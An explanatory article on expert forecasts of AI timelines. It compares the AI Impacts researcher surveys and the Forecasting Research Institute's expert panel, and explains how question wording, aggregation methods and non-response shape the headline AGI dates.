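# Expert forecasts of AI timelines: who makes them, what they ask, and how comparable they are

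## What a forecast of AI timelines states

A forecast of AI timelines is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, or of how much it will have changed the economy by a stated year. AI researchers, experienced forecasters, economists and AI companies all publish such estimates. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though forecasters define it differently. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about timelines since 2016. Over the past five years or so, most published dates have become much earlier.

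According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey see a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Economists in a 2025–26 survey on the US economy gave a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth for the late 2040s, an unremarkable rate. These forecasts look odd together because they seem to describe machines that outperform every worker but barely affect economic growth.

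But the two groups answered different questions. The researchers' 2042 is an arrival forecast, which gives the date by which a stated AI capability will exist. The economists' 2.5% is an effect forecast, which gives the value of an economic quantity in a stated year. Whether and when a capability affects the economy also depends on what happens after it arrives.

### From capability to economic change

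*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, distinguishes three stages a forecaster may have in mind. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use that capability widely in products and everyday work. Economic and social transformation begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, jobs or national security. Language models largely drafted the review, and human researchers checked it.

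In bookkeeping, for example, the capability exists once an AI company's test system closes a small shop's accounts for the year with no human help. Deployment comes later, when most local accountants run such a system for their clients. The economy has changed when national statistics show fewer bookkeepers at work, or more output from each of them.

The gaps can be long. Sarma and colleagues note that in US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. They also warn against assuming the same delay for AI, since software spreads almost at once through the cloud (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and capable systems might help with their own deployment. But the ChatGPT figure only shows how fast people can start using a tool. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that over 80% of surveyed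 firms saw no effect of AI on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. For the next three years, the firms forecast modest effects, with productivity rising 1.4% and employment falling 0.7%.

People with very different expectations accept that the stages will not all arrive at once. Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports the personal forecast of Tao Lin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who expects systems at least as good as the best human experts in almost every field by about the end of 2027. But he does not expect human work to vanish overnight, because replacing physical labour would first require better robots, and then billions of them. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a conference keynote by a Princeton computer scientist who regards AI as a "normal technology", argues that no laboratory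 milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The two disagree about how much time separates the stages and what the final outcome will be.

Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. But different definitions explain only some of the disagreement between forecasts. The researchers' forecast of 2042 is for machines that are cheaper than people as well as better, which would give employers an obvious motive to switch to them. Anyone who expects ordinary growth for years afterwards needs a reason for the delay, such as regulation or a shortage of robots. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who look at the same data often still disagree after they have settled on a definition.

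It is not always clear which stage a question is about. AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labour", which it defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines *could be built* to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Taken literally, the question is about feasibility, but Sarma and colleagues read it as also requiring economic deployment, and some respondents may well have done the same.

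### Transformative AI

One common term, transformative AI, cuts across the stages because it defines a technology by the size of its effect. The definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

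Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of several ways. It could be able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could be able to perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for over half of the world's wages. An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could also be the main driver itself. The condition about jobs measures ability, so AI could meet it before any worker lost a job. Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other. He wanted a looser term than AGI that would include a system that greatly sped up science but lacked many human abilities. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

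In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that people kept underestimating the scale of change the phrase refers to, taking it for something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. To show the scale Open Philanthropy meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was far larger than anything that followed the Black Death or the world wars. He added that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect an impact of that size to have *happened* by 2036, only that AI might by then have more or less locked it in.

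Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth in her 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimates when enough computing power will be available to train such a system. During the industrial revolution, growth in world output rose about tenfold, from about 0.1% a year to about 1%. By analogy, transformative AI is software that would raise today's growth of 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. At 20% a year the world economy doubles in just under four years, compared with more than 23 years at 3%.

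The "if" makes Cotra's date a forecast of when the software will exist. The growth rate defines how powerful that software must be. If governments forbade its use, transformative AI in her sense could arrive without any jump in growth. Her median of about 2050 is therefore not a prediction that world output will grow by 20% that year.

Other forecasters have used "transformative AI" to mean the growth itself. After a forecasting tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants about transformative AI, which it defined as any scenario in which world output in one year exceeds 115% of the highest earlier figure. Hadshar and the institute report that the superforecasters among them (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions) gave this a median chance of 3.8% by 2070. They gave 13% to AGI by the same year, where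 AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. Some of them evidently thought that AGI could arrive by 2070 without growth of that kind by then.

The term's definition has kept changing. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four existing definitions and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, attributes to Karnofsky a definition that requires a transition "over a much shorter time period" than the earlier revolutions, but his 2016 wording did not include this condition. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky later focused on systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which is again a capability.

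### Probabilities, years and conditions

A headline year usually stands in for a probability distribution, that is, a spread of chances over all the years in which the event might happen, with some chance left over that it never does. Take an invented case. At the end of 2026 a forecaster considers when a shop will first sell a home robot that does a family's laundry without help, and she writes down these chances:

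| By the end of | Chance that it has happened | Average chance per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 3.8% |
| 2042 | 50% | 3.1% |
| 2060 | 70% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 80% | 0.25% |

Her median year, the year by which she gives the event a 50% chance, is 2042, and her 10% year is 2030. She gives 2042 itself about a 3% chance, slightly less than each year in the early 2030s. The remaining 50% is the chance that the robot comes after 2042 or not at all, and a fifth of her total probability lies beyond 2100.

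Real distributions can be just as wide. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 2060 as the median year for an AI system that passes a set of four tests, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. AI Impacts asks about such distributions in two ways, asking some respondents for the year in which the chance reaches a given level and others for the chance by a given year.

The economists' 2.5% is also a median, so it doesn't show how likely they think much faster or slower growth is. An economist could give that figure while seeing, say, a one-in-ten chance of growth several times as fast. The figure therefore conflicts less with the 2042 forecast than it appears to.

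A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first. Suppose the laundry forecaster gives the robot a 60% chance by 2034 if a cheap robotic hand goes on sale by 2028. She thinks the hand has only a 20% chance of going on sale by then, so her overall forecast of 25% implies a chance of about 16% without it (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 16% ≈ 25%). Reporting "60% by 2034" without mentioning the hand would more than double her overall forecast.

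The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that used conditional forecasts. Superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in two years. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The economists' survey also has conditional results. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reported that US growth could reach levels unseen since the Second World War under the fastest scenarios. Other conditions are easy to miss in the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the report of an earlier AI Impacts survey, gives its main dates on the assumption that "science continues undisrupted", so those dates don't account for a war or a deliberate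 slowdown.

Finally, a forecast needs a resolution criterion, the rule for deciding whether the event has happened. For the laundry robot, the rule might specify whether the robot counts if it costs as much as a house, or if the family must sort the clothes first. Small choices like these can change a forecast substantially. The superforecasters of 2022 gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. When the institute asked about AGI as a full substitute for human labour, they gave the 13% by 2070 mentioned above. A later deadline cannot make the same event less likely, so the difference in definition probably explains much of the gap. The comparison is loose, because the later survey had 78 superforecasters rather than about 30 and offered no reward for accuracy.

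### Who makes the forecasts

AI researchers who publish at the main conferences know the technology first-hand. But the careers charity 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that forecasting is a separate skill, and that a specialist in one type of algorithm may not have a good sense of the whole field. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that people answering surveys mostly gave off-the-cuff replies.

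Mixed expert panels include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and company staff, and their surveys can require more thought. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg, Canedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons.

Superforecasters are practiced at weighing evidence and putting numbers on it. Most earned the title in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and the company Good Judgment adds others who do very well on its open forecasting site. Murphy and colleagues cite research that found superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. It is unknown whether that accuracy extends to an unprecedented technology decades away, and few superforecasters are AI specialists.

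Anyone can submit a forecast on open platforms such as Metaculus, which combine the submissions. The combined forecast changes quickly in response to news and has a good record on well-specified, short-term questions, but the platforms seem to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

Modelling groups calculate a date explicitly from measurable trends, so outsiders can see which assumptions the date depends on. One of their inputs is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, normally 50% or 80%. The evaluation organisation METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at nearly five hours, meaning that the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The AI Futures Project is the best-known of these groups, and *Handoff at Frontier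 AI Companies* (2026) cites its update of November 2026, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

AI companies see their systems months before anyone else does, but they also need to raise money. 80,000 Hours judges that their leaders were too optimistic in the past, but have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

Economists know how earlier technologies spread and how rarely growth rates change, but they can say less about what an unreleased model will do. Statistical agencies, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, have the most detailed records of who works in which occupation, and they project employment by occupation about a decade ahead. They don't try to predict when AGI will arrive, and nobody should expect them to know.

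## The AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The latest survey gave a forecast of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the forecast was 2098. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same event, so the 56-year gap between the answers needs explaining.

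### Who answers

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In the first two rounds it wrote to authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Grace, who has led all four rounds, explains in *FAQ* (2025), a defence of the method, that her team writes individually to every author whose address it can find. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people. The median respondent that year had worked in their area of AI for five years. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and each person sees only a random selection of the questions.

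Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the December 2024 round to researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. Of these researchers, 2,052 (10%) replied. AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 people in the analysis. AI Impacts' 2023 round had more respondents (2,778), although its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

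| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 2061 | after 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts originally published 2059 as the HLMI year for 2022. Small corrections to its code and data later made it 2060, and both figures are in circulation.)

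The HLMI date hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the next one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between those last two surveys. AI Impacts also invited researchers from more venues, but according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, this made no notable difference to opinion. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, and a statistical test on half of the respondents indicated that this change was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005).

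Researchers' forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, and on average the 50% year moved only one year earlier. For 11 of the tasks it moved later. These forecasts had less room to move, since respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years. Still, the big revision was to the most distant and least specific of the goals, where respondents have the least evidence to base a forecast on.

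### The wording of the two questions

The survey counts HLMI as achieved once machines can do every task without help, and do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". For full automation of labour, the condition is that machines "could be built" to carry out every occupation unaided, with better results and at a lower cost than people. Both definitions include instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

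That instruction rules out Sarma and colleagues' reading, which counts deployment as part of full automation. Under the instruction, a shop assistant's job counts as automatable as soon as someone could build a machine to do it, even if no shop ever buys one.

Taken literally, the definitions also imply that full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI. An occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of simpler ones, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. In every round, however, the forecast date for full automation is later than the one for HLMI, by more than 60 years in the first three rounds and by 56 years in the latest.

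### From three answers to a headline year

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, rather than a full probability curve. Half of the respondents are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half are given numbers of years and estimate the probabilities. For HLMI, these are 10, 20 and 40 years from the date of the survey, and for full automation they are 10, 20 and 50.

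Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 round that AI Impacts published, sets out the raw answers. These are the medians:

| Question | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| Full automation of labour | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years, 90% in 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

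The question format alone, whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability, makes a large difference. Respondents asked for the year when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% put it 20 years away. Those asked for probabilities gave 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40. The same thing happens with much more concrete questions. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But among people asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

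In the 2023 survey, the processed forecasts put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years ahead in one question format and 34 years ahead in the other, or roughly 2040 and 2057. AI Impacts doesn't know which format gives more accurate forecasts, so it weights them equally. The published date of 2047 therefore combines answers from two groups that, as far as anyone can tell, differ only in how AI Impacts asked them the question. The trend towards shorter forecasts is better supported, because even the longer 2023 figure of 34 years is below the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

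The next step turns each person's three pairs into a full curve. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. If a respondent gives probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃* for the times *t₁*, *t₂* and *t₃*, the software looks for the gamma curve *F* with the smallest value of

(*p₁* − *F*(*t₁*))² + (*p₂* − *F*(*t₂*))² + (*p₃* − *F*(*t₃*))².

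A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, so the fit often misrepresents a respondent's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This reduced the chance of a later date, or never, from one in ten to one in several thousand. Such errors can occur because the fitting formula gives a miss of a few percentage points the same weight near certainty as near 50%, although it changes the odds far more near certainty. Adamczewski estimates that over 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He also tried curves that pass through all three points and was somewhat surprised that the combined result barely changed.

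Finally, AI Impacts averages the curves. For each year *t* it takes the mean of everyone's probabilities,

*F̄*(*t*) = (*F₁*(*t*) + *F₂*(*t*) + … + *F_N*(*t*)) / *N*,

and the headline is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It isn't the 50% year of the middle respondent, though press reports often make it sound like that. Averaging the years themselves would be hopeless. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, because a few people typed in gigantic numbers.

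### Why occupations come so much later than tasks

In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour. AI Impacts chose at random who got which question, so the gap between the forecasts must come from something about the questions, not from one having gone to more sceptical people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says its authors don't know the cause and discusses several possible explanations.

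One possible explanation is that "task" brings to mind something like translating a page or writing a program, while "occupation" brings to mind something like a nurse's whole shift, including lifting patients. AI Impacts tests its questions on volunteers who think aloud as they answer, and from those tests it thinks it possible that people include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. If so, the HLMI date is too early for the definition as written, since "every task" includes lifting patients.

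The same tests suggested that some people may take automating an occupation to mean that employers actually do it, despite the instruction. They would then add decades to their answers to allow for regulation, investment and habit. Consistent with this, Adamczewski found that the probabilities people gave for full automation by 2080 or 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, while those for HLMI show no such split. Different readings of the question would produce this split, but so would a genuine disagreement about whether machines can ever do some jobs, and these figures are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

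Before respondents reach the question about full automation, they estimate when machines could replace a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher, and name an existing occupation that they think will be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, the respondents' own field, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49), and arts, sport and media (39).

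Respondents who have just named the hardest job to automate will probably still have it in mind when they are asked about all jobs. Respondents to the HLMI question get no such reminder. If this explains the difference, the later date may not be the distorted one, because HLMI also covers the hardest jobs, and people who have thought about particular cases may have taken "every" more seriously.

The last possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents may therefore have allowed for wars and collapses when answering about full automation but not about HLMI. A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain much of the gap. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 55% within 40 years, and full automation 25% within 50 years. For disruption alone to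 explain this difference, they would have to think that a catastrophe will more likely than not block the technology for half a century.

The survey can't show which of these differences causes the gap, because they always occur together. Everyone who gets the occupation wording also gets the warm-up questions and no assumption about science. To separate the effects, AI Impacts would have to ask some people about full automation without the warm-up questions, or put those questions before HLMI. According to Portfolio, the reason for the gap remained unclear in the latest round, though the authors think the different definitions and wording may contribute.

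The gap is not the only apparent inconsistency in the answers. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but only 24 years to outperform human workers at every task. These forecasts are just about compatible, since hardly any human workers solve such problems. But a respondent who expected HLMI as defined would surely also expect it to solve mathematical problems quickly. Respondents seem to imagine a different scenario for each question and not check their answers against each other.

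The gap has narrowed, from 104 years in 2022 to 69 and then 56, mainly because the full-automation date was further off and so could fall by more years. That date has been falling for longer than the table shows. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median answers were 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation. By 2023 the answers to the same three questions were 40, 70 and 100 years.

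### What other calculations give

Adamczewski argues that the two questions are so alike that they amount to two wordings of one, and that AI Impacts should combine them. He pools the answers with equal weight. He also replaces the mean of the probabilities with the median. Together with his better-fitting curves, these changes turn the 2023 data into a rather different forecast:

| Calculation (2023 data) | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
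|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His 50% year for full automation under the original method is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The middle column changes mainly because of the pooling. For each question alone, his method gives almost the same 50% year as the original. Using the median instead of the mean mostly affects the outer columns, as an invented example shows. Suppose five researchers give full automation by 2100 chances of 0%, 0%, 5%, 95% and 100%. The mean is 40%, but the median is 5%. For 2300, the same five say 10%, 60%, 95%, 100% and 100%, so the mean is 73% and the median is 95%. A few confident people pull the mean above the median at first, and a few doubters hold it below the median later. The original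 method doesn't reach an 80% chance of full automation until 2843 because, although most respondents are nearly certain of it long before then, the rest give probabilities low enough to keep the mean under 80%.

Some other ways of combining probabilities give confident forecasters more influence. If two people say 1% and 10%, their mean is 5.5%. If the first person instead says 0.1%, a probability ten times lower, the mean drops only to about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use this second method unmodified because so many of the researchers' curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single such value would determine the combined result. He informally estimates that the simple mean behaves as if nobody could go below 10% or above 90%. He considers that extreme, given that AI Impacts explicitly asks people for their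 10% and 90% years.

He reports high confidence that his curves are an improvement, though they make little difference. He reports moderate confidence in pooling and very low confidence in the switch to the median, which makes a large difference.

One argument for pooling the HLMI and full automation answers is that AI Impacts already merges two question formats that produce HLMI dates 17 years apart, so it can't object in principle to combining answers that depend on the wording. Another is that separate results let people choose the one they like. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. People who learn about the survey second-hand will rarely find out that the same researchers gave a date in the next century when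 asked about jobs.

But pooling only makes sense if respondents understood both questions to be about the same thing. If many of them answered the occupation question with adoption in mind, 2073 combines forecasts of two different events. It seems safer always to report the two dates separately. Adamczewski's other proposal, to quote two points on the curve instead of a single year, is sound whether or not the answers are pooled.

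His figures also show how much the respondents disagreed. When asked, in effect, about automation by 2048, a quarter of them gave it less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The narrow band around the average in the original charts shows only how precisely the survey measures that average, though it is easy to mistake for the range of opinion. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart. The researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will arrive, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

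Part of this spread comes from the wording and format of the questions, so some of it may not be disagreement. Adamczewski mentions a purist's view that expert opinion on the matter is "undefined or unstable". Grace concedes that the predictions are inconsistent across framings and that most individuals must be quite inaccurate, and she asks readers to treat the results as rough estimates. She argues that the predictions are still worth collecting because every policy on AI already relies on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

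### Who is missing

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in December 2024 did not reply, and response rates in earlier rounds were only somewhat higher. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI never opened the 2023 survey and would have answered differently.

In a long reply, Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but suggests a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers, with similar methods, had a response rate of 4%. Her team pays respondents $50, sends many reminders and keeps the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question that year, 95% reached the end, so few people quit because they disliked the questions. Respondents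 who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

Most of this supports the survey's results on the dangers of AI and is less relevant to its dates. The invitation mentions progress, though not risk, and people who expect a lot of progress may be keener to reply. Grace does have some evidence on timing, which suggests a bias in the opposite direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expect HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Counting them in their proper proportion would make the date earlier, though simple reweighting suggests by about a year at most. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. These comparisons can't show whether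 non-respondents differ in their opinions from respondents of the same sex and background.

Her defence also concerns the 2023 round, when 15% replied. The response rate then fell by a third in the same round that the HLMI date came forward another five years, so some of that shift could reflect a change in who answered.

The survey also has thin coverage of the companies that build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that the authors think researchers at these companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the six venues. The authors do not claim to represent the AI industry or all AI experts. If the missing researchers expect a date close to the one given by Tao Lin at Anthropic, about the end of 2027, their absence makes the survey's date later. Including more of them would have a limited effect, because the average gives someone who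 trains the newest models the same weight as anyone else with a paper at one of the venues.

Finally, the answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, and the survey's history suggests that this matters for the dates. The HLMI date moved by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The latest respondents gave their date of 2042 at the end of 2024, almost a year before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and might well name an earlier year today. Portfolio remarks that the answers' age does not make them less significant, which may be true of those about general attitudes to risk.

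## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. It surveys the same people repeatedly to try to avoid a problem with the AI Impacts surveys, where a date may move because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers replied. The panel was asked about AGI in the spring of 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2050 if they do. Without that condition, the experts' forecast reaches 50% in about 2057.

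### Who answers, and for what reward

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a paper on the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, and reports their answers separately.

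The institute looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, whereas AI Impacts writes to everyone with a recent paper at certain venues. It found computer scientists through citation rankings and top-rated conference papers, and economists through citation rankings, an existing panel of prominent economists and conferences on AI. It picked company staff from the contributors to leading language models and the technical teams of heavily funded AI firms, and policy specialists from think tanks. It also let the people it invited recommend others, asking each for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

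Most of the experts the institute approached did not take part. Its lists for the four groups had about 4,000 names, and 280 (7%) completed a survey. Among company staff, only 57 of 1,640 did. The rest of the 339 participants joined by other routes, such as recommendations. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents.

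To correct for this, the institute weights the answers so that the sample resembles its original list in age, experience, education, region, gender, ties to effective altruism and employment at a top lab. Each of the four groups counts for a quarter of the result. Murphy and colleagues report that the weighting barely changes any of the forecasts. That is reassuring about effective altruists but less so about the labs, because the method assumes that lab staff who answer think like those who don't, and people who expect AGI within two years may well be too busy to answer.

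Each survey has five or six questions, and the institute plans to send one about every month for at least three years. It pays experts $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey, and superforecasters half as much. Members of the public get $8 per survey. The institute also offers prizes for accuracy and for well-argued written explanations.

For yes-or-no questions, the institute measures accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose a panelist thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she answers 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she answers 100%, it is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. She does best by giving her real opinion. This incentive only works for questions whose answers become known while the panel is still running, such as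 those about next year's benchmark scores.

### Why ask the same people again

An invented example shows how separate surveys can mislead. In the first year, five researchers say 2040 and five say 2060, so the average is 2050. In the second year, nobody has changed their mind, but three of those who said 2060 don't reply. The average is now about 2046, so opinion seems to have moved by four years. With a panel, the institute can compare the seven remaining people's answers with their earlier ones and see that none of them changed their forecast.

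A panel also builds a forecasting record for each member. Once enough short-term questions have been settled, the institute can check whether the members who got them right have different long-term views from the rest. A good short-term record wouldn't prove that a member is right about 2050, but it is better evidence than their job title.

One weakness of panels is that members drop out. 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first, though the number fell only another 4% in the third. If people who see little value in the exercise leave first, comparing the remaining members' forecasts over time won't make up for the missing views. Panelists can also see how their forecasts compare with other people's, so some may move theirs towards the majority's.

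### The AGI question

The institute put the AGI question in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

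- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues, by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

For tax advisers, this means the system must beat one of the best advisers in town at 90% of the desk work. It must do the same for translators, architects and every other mainly non-physical occupation. If an adviser's work costs $60 an hour, the system may cost up to $300 for the same amount of work. At that price, most firms would keep their advisers unless they badly needed the speed or quality. AGI in this sense could therefore be on sale for some time without replacing many people.

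The definition is easier to meet than HLMI in that it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. But it sets a higher standard of performance and requires a product that people can buy.

A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as arriving in the first year that an AI product on the market does better than the best people at "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This version has no limit on cost and doesn't require success in every occupation, but it compares the system with the best human instead of the 90th percentile. The footnote is probably a loose summary, because the institute presents its results alongside the two criteria and says the results apply to "this definition". If panelists did see the footnote's wording, it is unclear whether it would have made their dates earlier or later.

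The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

### What the years mean without the condition

The years 2039, 2050 and 2065 leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

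| By | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so a straight line between them gives 2057 or 2058. The true curve probably reaches 62.5% slightly sooner, because the conditional chance is likely to rise faster in the early 2050s than in the early 2060s. It rises on average by about 2.3 percentage points a year between 2039 and 2050, by 1.7 points a year until 2065 and by 0.7 after that.

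For the superforecasters, the same multiplication gives an overall chance of 40% by 2047, so their 50% year is also later than the published one. The institute's headline leaves out the condition and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which many readers will take to mean a 50% chance of AGI by that year.

The figure of 2057 is only approximate, because the institute calculates each median separately. It takes the middle answer for the chance before 2100, then the middle answer for the 25% year, and so on, and these may come from different people. Multiplying the medians together doesn't necessarily give the median of what individuals believe. Take three invented experts:

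| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

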